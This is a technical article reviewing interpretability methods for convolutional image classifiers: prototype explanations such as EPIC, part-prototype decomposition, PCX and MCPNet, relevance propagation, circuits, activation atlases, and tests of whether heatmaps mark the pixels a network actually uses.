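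Like Boubekki and Clemmensen's theorem, the proof requires average pooling followed by a single linear layer, so the conservation group with the VGG-16 from the earlier example could not use EPIC. *PiPS* (2026) extends the idea to semantic segmentation networks, which assign a class to each pixel rather than to the whole image. It applies a trainable rotation and adjusts the final layer to preserve the network's output. EPIC also needs training images to display. *ProDG* (2026) aims to avoid this with generated prototypes that require no data.

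### What high purity guarantees

EPIC's prototypes have to be judged by purity and by the images themselves, because unchanged predictions are no evidence that the prototypes are good. Bau and colleagues' random rotations also left the predictions unchanged but made the channels much harder to interpret.

High purity makes a channel's top images similar in the network's feature space, at least at their peaks. If two images both have a purity of 1 for channel k, their activations at the peak are non-zero only in that channel, so they point in the same direction. For an orthogonal U and a purity of at least q, the cosine similarity between the two lists of activations is at least 2q² − 1, both before and after the rotation. This lower bound is 0.80 at a purity of 0.95 but falls to about zero at 0.7.

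Whether they also look similar to a person depends on the features. No matrix can separate a lipstick from a boar if the network produces the same activations for both, but if the two share one channel and differ in others, U may be able to give each its own channel. Borycki and colleagues show a single hand-picked but encouraging example, in which the images used to explain a blue jay with ResNet-18 are unrelated before training and consistent afterwards.

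The ranking also uses the activations at all positions, whereas purity is measured at only one. A photograph of gravel with an activation of 4 at all nine positions outranks a photograph of a bird with 9 at its eye and 0 elsewhere. Purity is then measured at one of the gravel's positions, although the other eight supply most of the channel's contribution.

Borycki and colleagues allow U to be either orthogonal or merely invertible. Suppose red wings give activations of (3, 4) and brown wings (4, 3). The cosine between them is 0.96, and an orthogonal matrix can't change it, so it can't make both pure, with each active only in its own channel. An invertible matrix can, by turning them into (1, 0) and (0, 1). This shrinks what they share but keeps their difference the same size. A disturbance of (0.1, −0.1) therefore rises from 3% to 14% of the length of the red-wing activations. More flexible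 matrices can produce purer prototypes that are also more sensitive to noise.

In both cases, there are only as many new channels as filters, so a layer that stores dogs, cats and cars in two channels by superposition can't give each a pure channel, whatever U is. Sparse autoencoders can, but their approximate reconstruction may change the predictions.

### Splitting a class's weights into parts

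EPIC chooses one set of coordinates for all classes. Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, had already found another way to get prototypes without changing predictions, although Borycki and colleagues describe EPIC as the first post-hoc method to use prototypes. Tan and colleagues start from the weights of a single class, v (one row of the matrix A), and split them into k part-prototypes:

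v = p̃₁ + p̃₂ + … + p̃ₖ

The class score is the average of z · v over all positions, where z is the list of activations at a position. It therefore splits exactly into one score per part, each with its own heatmap of the products z · p̃ᵢ. Every area of these heatmaps counts toward the score, whereas a ProtoPNet heatmap can highlight several areas even though only the best match counts.

There are infinitely many ways to write v as a sum, so the method has to find meaningful parts. It first collects the activations at every position of the class's training images in a matrix F. Non-negative matrix factorization then approximates F as the product EP, where E and P contain no negative numbers. The k rows of P are the initial parts, and E gives the strength of each part at each position. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) calls this factorization the common formulation for finding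 concepts in a trained network. Without negative numbers, parts can only add and never cancel, which tends to produce recognisable pieces. Tan and colleagues found heads, wings and bellies of birds with k = 3, and also legs and breasts with k = 5.

These parts describe the class's images but don't add up to v. The method scales each one by a number αᵢ to get as close to v as possible, which leaves a remainder:

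R = v − (α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + … + αₖpₖ)

It then divides the remainder R among the parts. Dividing R in proportion to the αᵢ gave much less consistent prototypes, so Tan and colleagues instead search for shares whose heatmaps resemble those of the parts they are added to. Each final prototype p̃ᵢ is a scaled part plus its share of R.

The remainder might sound like a minor correction, but on ImageNet it supplies most of the accuracy:

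| Parts per class (ResNet-34) | Without the remainder | With the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.4% | 75.1% |
| 5 | 20.4% | 75.1% |
| 10 | 28.4% | 75.1% |

The cardinals and blue jays from the previous section show why. Cardinals have typical activations of (5, 4) and weights of (1, −1), while blue jays have (4, 5) and (−1, 1). If each class has one part, set to its typical activations, the best scale for both is 1/41. On a typical cardinal, the scaled parts alone give "cardinal" a score of 1 and "blue jay" a score of 0.98, while the original weights give 1 and −1. The lead shrinks from 2 points to 0.02 because the parts represent what each bird looks like, and the two birds look mostly alike. With 1,000 classes, leads that small would often disappear. The remainder, which is (0.88, −1.10) for "cardinal", contains what distinguishes the two birds.

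No picture shows the remainder by itself. An explanation might show a heatmap on a cardinal's head, next to heads from the training images, and give the head's contribution as 3 points. The location and the 3 points are both exact. But the points come largely from the head's share of the remainder, which is whatever distinguishes this head from those of other species. The picture doesn't show what that is. It could be the colour, the crest or the shape of the beak.

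The final prototypes stay on recognisable parts. Tan and colleagues measured the share of prototypes that consistently activate on the same annotated part across bird photographs. With ResNet-34, it was 62.3% for their method, 53.3% for the best earlier part-prototype network they tested, and 15.1% for ProtoPNet. Adding the remainder increased this share when they used five or ten parts. So the method is good at locating the evidence for a class but less good at showing what that evidence is.

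### Prototypes of mixtures

After U is applied, EPIC's prototypes no longer correspond to the network's individual filters. In the example, the first new channel is 0.6 times the first filter's activation plus 0.8 times the second's. If that channel's top images all show red wings, we can't infer from them what either filter responds to. In a ResNet-50, each new channel can mix 2,048 filters. The part-prototypes have the same limitation, since each is also a list of weights on all the channels.

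How serious this is depends on what someone wants to explain. The argument for studying single filters was that each one passes through its own ReLU before later layers use it. After the last feature map, however, the network only takes an average and multiplies by a matrix, with no further ReLUs. The original channels therefore have no special role in this part of the computation, and someone who wants to know why a photograph scored highly for "cardinal" loses nothing by using mixtures of them.

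The objection is much stronger for someone who wants to understand how the network builds its features. Individual filters take their inputs from earlier layers, so tracing a red-wing channel backwards means tracing every filter with a substantial weight in that row of U. Pictures of the new channels also can't serve as labels for the filters. The first filter in the example equals 0.6 times the first new channel minus 0.8 times the second. If the second new channel showed blue wings, we would have to describe the filter as "red wings, minus blue wings", which is accurate but doesn't describe any image.

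Another drawback of the freedom to choose U is that the prototypes may not be unique. Infinitely many matrices preserve the predictions, and purity is only one way to choose among them. A different measure, or a different starting point for the search, could lead to other prototypes for the same network, with no basis in the network's computation for preferring either set.

### Evidence that a positive ranking leaves out

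To explain a prediction, EPIC ranks the new channels by their contribution to the predicted class and shows the prototypes of the top few. Before ranking, it applies ReLU to the pooled channels, because Borycki and colleagues are interested only in positive prototypes. ReLU would change nothing in an unmodified ResNet, whose last feature map contains no negative values, but the rotation introduces them.

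Suppose the pooled values of two new channels are (2, −3), and the predicted class has weights of (1.5, −2). The contributions are 1.5 × 2 = 3 and −2 × −3 = 6, for a total score of 9. ReLU turns the −3 into 0, so the explanation lists only the 3 points from the first channel and omits the second channel, which contributed two-thirds of the score. EPIC's negative prototypes could illustrate this contribution, but the ranking never selects them.

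The top-ranked channels also omit evidence against the class. A channel with a positive value and a negative weight passes through the ReLU but ranks at the bottom. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) suggests that such channels can be essential. It reports that single channels retain much of the whole scene, and that the class weights bring out the object by cancelling the rest. For example, one channel might have 3 points of bird and 4 points of background, and another only 4 points of background. With weights of 1 and −1, the background cancels and 3 points of bird remain. A list of positive contributions would show only the first channel, with 7 points, 4 of them from the background.

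PIP-Net avoids the problem of contributions cancelling because none of its values or weights can be negative. In an ordinary network, cancellation is part of the computation, so an explanation has to include both positive and negative contributions.

Ranking channels by their contributions to one class can also give the wrong impression of why that class scored highest. A channel that adds 5 points to both "song sparrow" and the next-highest class may rank first, but it has no effect on which of the two scores higher. Ranking channels by the difference between their contributions to the two classes would fix this.

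Even with a better ranking, five channels may account for only a small part of a score. For InfoDisent, Struski and colleagues counted how many channels make up 95% of the total size of the contributions, ignoring their signs. On the bird photographs, InfoDisent needed far fewer channels than the original ResNet-34. An EPIC explanation could similarly report the share of the total that its five channels cover.

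## From single filters to an account of the whole network

Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* divides reverse engineering a network into two steps. The first is to describe every filter, and the second is to understand the weights that connect them. Without the second step, even correct descriptions of every filter don't show which filters matter to a particular output, how they act together, or how each one builds on the previous layer.

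A filter's activation is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose two channels in the last layer have mean activations of 8 and 2 for a photograph, and their weights for the predicted class are 0.1 and 3. The first channel adds 0.8 to the class score and the second adds 6, so ranking by activation would put the less important channel first.

### Passing relevance back to hidden filters

Below the last layer, no single weight links a filter to a class score. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), a method from 2015, deals with this by sharing out the score backwards, one layer at a time. If filter i has activation aᵢ and connects to filter j in the next layer with weight wᵢⱼ, it supplies zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ of filter j's total input zⱼ. It then gets the same share of filter j's relevance:

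R(i ← j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

The relevance of filter i is the sum of these amounts over all the filters it connects to. Suppose the channel with a relevance of 6 responds to zebras and gets its activation of 2 from three earlier filters. The stripe filter supplies 4, the mane filter 1 and the grass filter −3. Their relevances are 12, 3 and −9, which still add up to 6. The total is exact only if the channel has no constant term, because that term would take a share too. The example also shows a weakness of this method, which is that the shares become very large when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel and zⱼ is close to zero. A common remedy, the ε-rule, adds a small number to the denominator to keep it away from zero.

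In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues extended LRP to show where in an image a single filter's contribution comes from. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) runs LRP's backward pass, but at the filter's layer it sets the relevance of every other channel to zero before continuing to the pixels. This gives a heatmap for one channel and one class, whose values add up to the channel's contribution.

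For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap highlighted the head but didn't show whether colour or shape mattered there. CRP found channels for red spots and black eyes on the head and channels for dots on the body, with the dots contributing most.

CRP also revealed differences between filters that a catalogue might list as duplicates. Four filters in a VGG-16 activate on buttons and keys. For a photograph of a remote control, the two that respond to round buttons had positive relevance, while one that responds to laptop keys had negative relevance. For a photograph of a laptop, the signs were almost reversed. The fourth filter had little relevance in either case but was highly relevant to typewriter keyboards.

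Achtibat and colleagues therefore choose a filter's example images by relevance instead of activation. The top-activating images of several VGG-16 filters suggested that they respond to white strokes. The images in which the filters were most relevant suggested that the network uses them more specifically to detect writing. In photographs of safes, the writing was a watermark. Setting the filters to zero showed that the watermark helped the network recognise a safe but wasn't decisive. One of these filters was also relevant to watermarked photographs of whistles, mops and can openers. It also helps the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it could harm the recognition of classes for which it is legitimately useful.

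To test whether such explanations help people, the researchers asked non-experts to judge whether a thick black border had influenced a prediction. Five groups of 25 participants each used a different explanation method. With CRP heatmaps and example images, participants recognised the border's influence in 89% of the cases where it existed and correctly ruled it out in 73% of the others. The figures for Grad-CAM, the next best method, were 75% and 53%. But participants rated CRP's explanations the least clear of the five. They also knew in advance which fault to look for, so the study doesn't show whether they would have found an unexpected one.

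### Prototypes of how a network decides

A list of relevant filters for one photograph doesn't show whether that combination is normal for the network. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, address this with Prototypical Concept-based Explanations, or PCX. The method leaves the trained classifier unchanged:

1. For every training image of a class, compute the relevance of each channel in a chosen layer to that class. This gives each image a vector ν with one number per channel. In the last layer before an averaging head, these numbers are the products A[n, k] · vₖ.
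2. Fit a Gaussian mixture model to the vectors of each class. The model describes them as a few overlapping clouds. Each cloud has a centre μᵢ, a share λᵢ of the images, and a covariance matrix Σᵢ, which records how much each channel's relevance varies and which channels vary together.
3. Treat each centre as a prototype, and display it as the training image with the nearest vector.
4. For a new prediction, compute the log-likelihood log( Σ λᵢ · N(ν; μᵢ, Σᵢ) ), where N is the density of a Gaussian cloud and the sum runs over the clouds of the predicted class. A low value means that the network has decided in an unusual way.
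5. Subtract the closest prototype from ν to see which filters the network relied on more or less than usual.

A ProtoPNet prototype represents part of an image, whereas a PCX prototype represents a typical combination of evidence. In one example, a network classified a photograph as a flamingo. Feathers had 4.6% of the relevance, close to the prototype's 4.3%. Water had more relevance than in the prototype (4.3% versus 2.3%), and red colour had less (1.3% versus 4.3%).

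How unusual these differences are depends on how much the relevances normally vary. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 percentage points for water and 1 point for red, and the two vary independently. Water is one standard deviation from the centre, which lowers the log-likelihood by 1²/2 = 0.5. Red is three standard deviations away, which lowers it by 3²/2 = 4.5, so the missing red is much more unusual than the extra water.

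Dreyer and colleagues tested whether relevance is a better basis for such prototypes than activation. They used three networks and 20 ImageNet classes. These are the results for VGG-16, averaged over several layers, with relevance computed by the ε-rule (higher is better):

| Test | Relevance | Maximum activation | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: effect on the class score of removing the prototype's top filters | 12.2 | 11.9 | 11.1 |
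| Stability: similarity of prototypes fitted to different subsets of the data | 91.7 | 99.3 | 98.7 |
| Sparseness: concentration on a few filters | 37.1 | 7.1 | 11.4 |
| Coverage: matching new images to the right one of eight related classes | 56.4 | 27.5 | 24.8 |
| Outlier detection: recognising images from related classes as outliers | 70.9 | 54.3 | 55.8 |

Activation was better than relevance only on stability. Relevance was slightly better on faithfulness and much better on sparseness and on separating related classes, such as species of cat. Some of the improvement in separation may be built into the method, because relevance is computed for a specific class and so already reflects that class's weights.

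Multiplying each activation by its gradient, as PURE does, gave nearly the same results as the ε-rule for VGG-16 and ResNet-18. This is expected, since the basic LRP rule reduces to that product when ReLU is the only nonlinearity. For EfficientNet, which uses a different nonlinearity, the ε-rule scored much higher on coverage (71.3 against 50.8).

The likelihoods can also help detect photographs of things a classifier wasn't trained to recognize. A network trained on birds will assign a species even to a photograph of a kitchen. For three networks trained on CUB-200, PCX separated birds from unrelated images with an average score of 98.0, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The best of three methods designed for this task scored 92.0. For networks trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one of those methods was slightly better than PCX.

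The researchers acknowledge that estimating the covariance matrices becomes unstable with few images. For 512 channels, each matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, while CUB-200 has only about 30 training images per species. A simpler version of PCX, which uses only the Euclidean distance to the nearest prototype, avoids the problem and still scored 97.1.

A more basic limitation is that typical decisions can be wrong. In ImageNet's "carton" class, the most relevant filter in the prototype responds to a Chinese watermark. PCX would therefore rate a new photograph with the watermark as typical, even though the network was relying on the wrong evidence. Someone has to inspect the prototypes before trusting the distances. When the researchers did so, they found tigers labelled "tiger cat", buses labelled "passenger car", and a cluster of photographs of cats in boxes, in which the network used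 cat filters as evidence for "carton".

### A map of combined activations

PCX covers one class at a time. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped the combinations of activations that occur across a whole layer. They ran one million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations of all the channels in a layer at one random position in each photograph. The UMAP algorithm placed the resulting million vectors on a plane, with similar vectors close together. The researchers then divided the plane into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell, and used activation maximization to make a picture of each average. The result is a map of synthetic prototypes for combinations of channels. Each cell is labeled with the class whose score its average vector is estimated to raise most.

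In a middle layer, the cells that support "fireboat" show windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly, so the network needs the cranes and water to tell the two apart.

The map also led to testable predictions. One cell that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" looked like a baseball, apparently because red stitching resembles a shark's teeth and gums. Pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the prediction to great white shark. When the researchers tested ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each, about two in five photographs switched to the intended class. With the best patch size and corner of the image, about one in two switched.

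This is much better evidence than a plausible picture, since the researchers found the patches by reading the map. But they chose the patches by hand, some pairs of classes produced none that worked, and the map didn't show which photographs would switch. The map also depends on the photographs sampled, the settings of UMAP and the size of the grid. Related features appear at unrelated places in the atlases of different layers, so a reader can't follow "water" from one layer to the next.

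### Prototypes at several depths

Wang, Wang and Chiu (2024), in *MCPNet*, use several layers for the classification itself. Their network has no linear head. It divides the channels at four depths into groups and forms one prototype per group. In ResNet-50, the four depths have 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, so groups of 32 give 120 prototypes. The network classifies an image as follows:

1. For each group, use principal component analysis to find the main direction of its activations across the training set, with more weight on strong activations. This direction is the prototype.
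2. Compute the cosine similarity between the prototype and the group's activations at every position in the new image. Keep the maximum and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1.
3. Treat the list of responses as a distribution and compare it with the average distribution of each class. The class with the smallest Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure that is 0 for identical distributions, is the prediction.

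With two prototypes and responses scaled to add up to 1, an image with responses (0.7, 0.3) would have a divergence of 0.006 from a class with (0.6, 0.4) and 0.082 from one with (0.3, 0.7). Training moves images towards the average of their own class and away from the others. A second loss makes the groups within a layer differ. Adding it lowered accuracy on Caltech101, a set of photographs in 101 classes, from 94.21% to 93.88%, but without it several prototypes showed the same thing.

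On CUB-200-2011, MCPNet was more accurate than an ordinary classifier with ResNet-50 (80.15% against 77.94%) and slightly less accurate with Inception v3 (78.94% against 79.43%) and ConvNeXt-tiny (83.45% against 84.55%). On animals it had not seen in training, it reached 73.79% with five example photographs of each, while an ordinarily trained network using the same method of comparison reached 60.55%.

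The comparisons with other part-prototype networks are less convincing. PIP-Net reached only 6.76% accuracy with Inception v3, which looks more like failed training than a weakness of its prototypes. When Wang and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 trained on nature photographs, as is common for these networks, MCPNet reached 86.28%, compared with 82.33% for PIP-Net and 87.63% for ST-ProtoPNet.

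MCPNet's prototypes tend to show colours in early layers and parts of objects in later ones, so its explanations cover more of the network than those based on the last layer. But its classifier compares all 120 responses side by side, so it doesn't show how a prototype for a head depends on earlier ones for colour or texture. Like ProtoPNet, MCPNet also can't explain the network it started from.

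### How weights assemble a car detector

Researchers have to read the weights between filters to find out how one filter builds on others. Olah and colleagues use the term "circuit" for a set of filters and the weights that connect them. In one of their examples, a car filter in layer mixed4c of InceptionV1 uses earlier filters for windows and wheels. Each connection is a small grid of weights, so it shows where a pattern has to appear as well as how much it counts. Windows at the top of the grid count in favour of a car, as do wheels at the bottom.

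A simplified version with invented weights could look like this:

| Position | Weight for windows | Weight for wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | −1 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | −1 | 1 |

If windows at the top have an activation of 3 and wheels at the bottom have an activation of 2, the car filter gives 3 + 2 = 5. An upside-down car gives −3 − 2 = −5, which ReLU changes to 0. Wheels alone at the bottom, as on a bicycle, give 2. A page of top-activating images would show only upright cars, so it couldn't support the predictions for the upside-down car or the bicycle.

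CRP can trace similar connections for a single image. In a photograph of a bee-eater, a kind of bird, Achtibat and colleagues traced the relevance of a filter they named "animal on branch" back to earlier filters for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. The weights show every route by which a filter can become active, and CRP identifies the ones that mattered in one photograph.

Olah and colleagues point out that claims about circuits are testable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. Their best evidence comes from simpler filters that detect curves. They set the weights of a curve detector by hand, using only their understanding of how it works, and the result behaved much like the original. They report no such test for the car filter.

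Even the curve detectors have many small weights that the researchers don't understand. Some of the connections they display also pass through an intermediate step with its own ReLU, and they ignore this ReLU when they multiply out the weights. The same shortcut produced a blank picture for the filter that responds to edges in both directions.

Polysemantic filters make circuits even harder to read. If a filter with five meanings connects to another with five, the weights between them represent 25 possible connections. This problem affects the car circuit in the next layer, because of the superposition described earlier.

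### Cataloguing every unit

Two neighbouring layers with 512 filters each have 262,144 pairs of filters, so studying whole networks by hand is impractical. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for describing units automatically. SemanticLens collects the images that most strongly activate each unit, uses CRP to crop away irrelevant areas, feeds the crops to CLIP and averages the resulting vectors. On ImageNet, 30 images per unit are enough for a stable average.

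A user can then type "watermark" and find the units whose vectors are most similar to CLIP's vector for the word. CRP then shows which of them contributed to a given prediction. The same vectors can be used to compare two networks, or to sort a network's units into those that fit an expected list of concepts, those that match known false clues, and those that match neither. The third group is useful because it may include concepts that nobody thought to test for.

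Averaging represents polysemantic units poorly. Suppose the CLIP vectors for cats and cars were at right angles. A unit that responds equally to both would get a vector halfway between them, with a cosine of 0.71 to each. A search for "cat" would rank it below a pure cat unit, and any single label would be incomplete. SemanticLens also measures polysemanticity, but it can flag such a unit only if both meanings appear among the top images. Several of the same researchers had argued in the CRP paper for choosing example images by relevance, but SemanticLens chooses them by activation.

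### What a complete catalogue could predict

Even a catalogue that labels every filter correctly might not be enough to predict what a network does. Two classifiers could have identical filters, and therefore the same catalogue, but different heads. Suppose a photograph gives the filter for round buttons an activation of 2 and the filter for laptop keys an activation of 1. "Remote control" scores 5 if the head's weights for these filters are 3 and −1, but only 1 if they are −1 and 3.

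Adding the weights solves this problem but leaves another, because labels are less precise than activations. Suppose a later filter computes ReLU(windows + wheels − 6). It outputs 1 for a photograph with windows at 4 and wheels at 3, and 0 for one with windows at 4 and wheels at 1. Both photographs contain windows and wheels, so the labels alone don't distinguish them. Errors of this kind can build up over many layers.

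Olah and colleagues accept that claims about circuits are much narrower than claims about a whole network's behaviour, but they hope that, with enough effort, researchers could break the broader claims down into claims about circuits. In one sense this must be possible, because the filters and their weights are the whole network. But using all of them at full precision means running the network, which reproduces its output without explaining it. Nobody has yet shown that a description short enough for a person to follow would predict that output nearly as well.

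## Whether the explanations show what the network uses

A prototype explanation usually places a marked patch of a photograph next to a patch from a training image. If both patches show a red wing, most people will conclude that the wing caused the activation and that the network matched the two wings by colour. Either conclusion can be wrong even when the explanation correctly reports how much the match adds to the class score. That amount is calculated from the activations, but the patches come from a separate procedure that runs afterwards. Even if both conclusions are right, the explanation may not help anyone judge a prediction. Researchers have run separate studies of whether the marked patch caused the activation, whether the network matched the patches for the reason people assume, and whether the explanations are useful. Most of these studies used ProtoPNet, not the channels of an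 ordinary classifier.

### Why an enlarged heatmap can mark the wrong place

To show a match, ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph, so that each position stands for a block of 32 × 32 pixels. But in the last layers of a deep network, the receptive field of one position can cover the whole photograph, and the enlargement ignores how the earlier layers combined those pixels. In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) point out that ProtoPNet's code calculates the size of the receptive field but never uses it.

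Suppose a prototype reaches a similarity of 5 at a position whose block contains a branch, and a bird's wing fills the next block. Blacking out the branch lowers the similarity to 4.5, while blacking out the wing lowers it to 1. The enlarged heatmap marks the branch even though the similarity depends far more on the wing.

Channels have the same problem, because positions in the feature map are not regions of the photograph. The contribution of each EPIC channel to the score is exact, but a box showing where the channel is active may miss the pixels that caused the activation.

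### Tracing a match back to the pixels

Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, replaced the enlargement with a backward pass through the network, called Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP). It extends LRP, the method that shares out a score layer by layer, to ProtoPNet's prototypes:

1. Take the similarity score of one prototype and assign all of it to the position of the best match.
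2. Divide it among the channels at that position in proportion to 1/(d + ε), where d is the squared difference between the image's activation and the prototype's value in that channel, and ε is a small constant.
3. Pass each channel's share back to the pixels with LRP, counting only positive contributions in the convolutional layers.

If the similarity is 5 and two channels have squared differences of 0.01 and 0.04, the first channel gets about 4 of the 5 and the second about 1. A channel that is inactive in both the image and the prototype matches perfectly, so it gets a very large share. This is consistent with using a distance, under which a shared absence is a match, but a heatmap can't mark the pixels of a feature that is absent from the image.

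To compare PRP with ProtoPNet's own heatmaps, Gautam and colleagues planted a fault. They added a yellow square, like a sticky note, to every stop sign in a set of training photographs and trained a ProtoPNet with ten prototypes per class. The network recognised all stop signs with the square but only 6.5% of those without it. No heatmap clearly singled out the square, though two of the ten stop-sign prototypes seemed to respond to part of it. The researchers removed those two and then refitted the classification weights of the rest:

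| Stop signs | Original network | Two prototypes removed | Weights refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the square | 100% | 21.6% | 88.8% |
| Without the square | 6.5% | 38.2% | 38.2% |

After refitting, the square still made a difference of about 50 percentage points, so the remaining prototypes must have carried information about it too. Someone relying on the heatmaps could have removed two prototypes and wrongly believed the fault was gone.

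In a second network, only half of the training stop signs had the square. The heatmaps again linked two prototypes to the square, while PRP suggested that all ten responded to it to some extent. Removing the two prototypes left accuracy on marked signs at 100%. Gautam and colleagues take this as further evidence that the heatmaps are misleading, but it is weaker evidence than the first result because this network also recognised 94.6% of the signs without a square, so it could have identified the marked signs by their other features.

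PRP can also distinguish between things that are close together in an image. In a dataset where some of the horse photographs have a photographer's watermark, ProtoPNet's heatmap for one prototype covered a corner that contained both grass and text. PRP assigned most of the relevance there to the text.

### Blacking out the marked pixels

Xu-Darme and colleagues ran an independent test of PRP and the enlarged heatmaps. Besides ProtoPNet, they used ProtoTree, a classifier that sends an image down a decision tree according to which prototypes it matches. The test has four steps:

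1. Find the position where the image matches a prototype best, and record the similarity.
2. Rank the pixels by their importance according to the heatmap.
3. Black out the top 0.1% of pixels, then 0.2%, and so on up to 2%, and recompute the similarity at the same position each time.
4. Divide each new similarity by the original one and average the results.

A low average means the heatmap highlighted pixels that mattered. In the branch example, blacking out the wing would leave 0.2 of the similarity, while blacking out the branch would leave 0.9. The test stopped at 2% because networks can behave unpredictably on images with large areas missing.

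They also tested SmoothGrads, which averages the gradient of the similarity over several noisy copies of an image, and random heatmaps as a baseline. These are the averages for patches in test photographs:

| Network and photographs | Enlarged grid | PRP | SmoothGrads | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (VGG-19), cropped birds | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50), cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
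| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50), cars | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree (ResNet-50), birds | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree (ResNet-50), cars | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

For ProtoTree on birds, the enlarged grid was barely better than random. For ProtoPNet on cropped birds, it was only slightly worse than the other methods, probably because the bird fills most of the picture, so a heatmap is likely to land on it. The objection to ProtoPNet's heatmaps is therefore valid, but how serious it is depends heavily on the photographs.

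The backward methods and the random heatmaps both pick scattered pixels, but blacking out the random heatmaps' pixels had the least effect in every row. The backward methods' larger effect is therefore unlikely to come only from scattered black dots disturbing a network more than one solid patch does.

*Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the study, includes one example in which blacking out the 0.5% of pixels that PRP ranked highest reduced the similarity to about 2% of its original value. With SmoothGrads, the same effect took 1% of the pixels. Blacking out the pixels marked by the enlarged grid made almost no difference.

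The size of the region that matters also varies. With ResNet-50, ProtoPNet's prototypes lost 80% of their similarity before 2% of the pixels were removed (about 1,000 pixels, or roughly one 32 × 32 block). For ProtoTree's prototypes, and ProtoPNet's with VGG-19, the same drop required removing about 7%, or 3,500 pixels. A fixed rule such as marking the top 5% of pixels can't fit both.

A misplaced patch can make a sound network look faulty. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a patch as background if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird. For ProtoTree, 51.9% of test patches were background when located with the enlarged grid, but only 0.5% were when located with PRP. The grid therefore made ProtoTree appear to identify birds by their surroundings. For ProtoPNet with VGG-19, however, the figure fell only from 23.3% to 16.6%, so some of its apparent reliance on background is probably genuine.

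### Changing everything except the marked patch

If a box contains everything that a prototype responds to, changes outside it should not affect the prototype's activation. Sacha, Jura and colleagues tested this on the bird photographs of CUB-200-2011 in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023). For each photograph, they took the prototype with the highest activation and drew a box around the top 10% of its enlarged heatmap. An algorithm then adjusted the pixels outside the box in 40 small steps to lower that activation as much as possible.

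| Network (ResNet-34 layers) | Shift of the box | Drop in activation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

The shift is 1 minus the IoU of the boxes before and after the change.

These figures measure how much the rest of the image can influence a prototype when an algorithm searches for the most harmful change. The influence may be much smaller in an ordinary photograph. Even under attack, ProtoPNet's prototypes kept about three-quarters of their activation on average. The benchmark therefore shows that pixels outside the box can affect a prototype's activation, but not that the pixels inside it are unimportant.

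Sacha and colleagues reduced the problem by changing how the network was trained. They passed each image through the network a second time with everything outside the active region masked, and penalized differences between the two heatmaps. They also covered random rectangles in the training images with grey or noise. With both changes, ProtoPNet's drop in activation shrank from 23.7% to 1.7%, and its accuracy on unmodified images stayed about the same. Training took about 40% longer because of the second pass.

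TesNet was the most robust network before any such training. Removing its special training losses made little difference, so Sacha and colleagues suspect that its robustness comes from how it measures similarity. TesNet projects the activations onto the prototype, as a filter does, instead of computing a distance.

ProtoPNet's logarithm may explain part of the difference. The brown-wing prototype (0.5, 0.5) has a similarity of 4.61 to a wing with activations (0.5, 0.4). If a change elsewhere in the photograph lowers the second activation to 0.36, the similarity falls by 14%, to 3.95, while the dot product falls by only 4%, from 0.45 to 0.43.

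This is mildly encouraging for channels used as prototypes, because their activations involve no distance and no logarithm. Wide receptive fields remain a problem, because channels inherit their receptive fields from the network they belong to. When Sacha and colleagues replaced ResNet-34 with VGG-16, ProtoPNet's activation dropped by only 7.0%, which they attribute to VGG's narrower receptive field. The benchmark didn't include PIP-Net, whose prototypes are channels, and it predates EPIC.

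### What the network counts as similar

A heatmap could locate a bird's head perfectly without showing which features of the head matched the prototype. Chen and colleagues report that the patches nearest to a ProtoPNet prototype generally show the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses or the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. But these patches, like a filter's top-activating images, are only the strongest matches. They also share many properties. Albatross heads have the same colour, shape and texture, and the prototype might depend on only one of these.

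Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, measured which properties matter. They made five altered copies of each bird photograph. One had less contrast, one had less saturated colours, and one had its hues replaced by their opposites. For the fourth, they distorted local shapes by shifting thin horizontal strips sideways, and for the fifth, they smoothed away texture. The importance of a property for a prototype is

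importance = similarity to the original − similarity to the altered copy

If a prototype's similarity is 4.0 for the original image, 3.9 after the hue is changed and 1.5 after the shape is distorted, hue has an importance of 0.1 and shape has an importance of 2.5.

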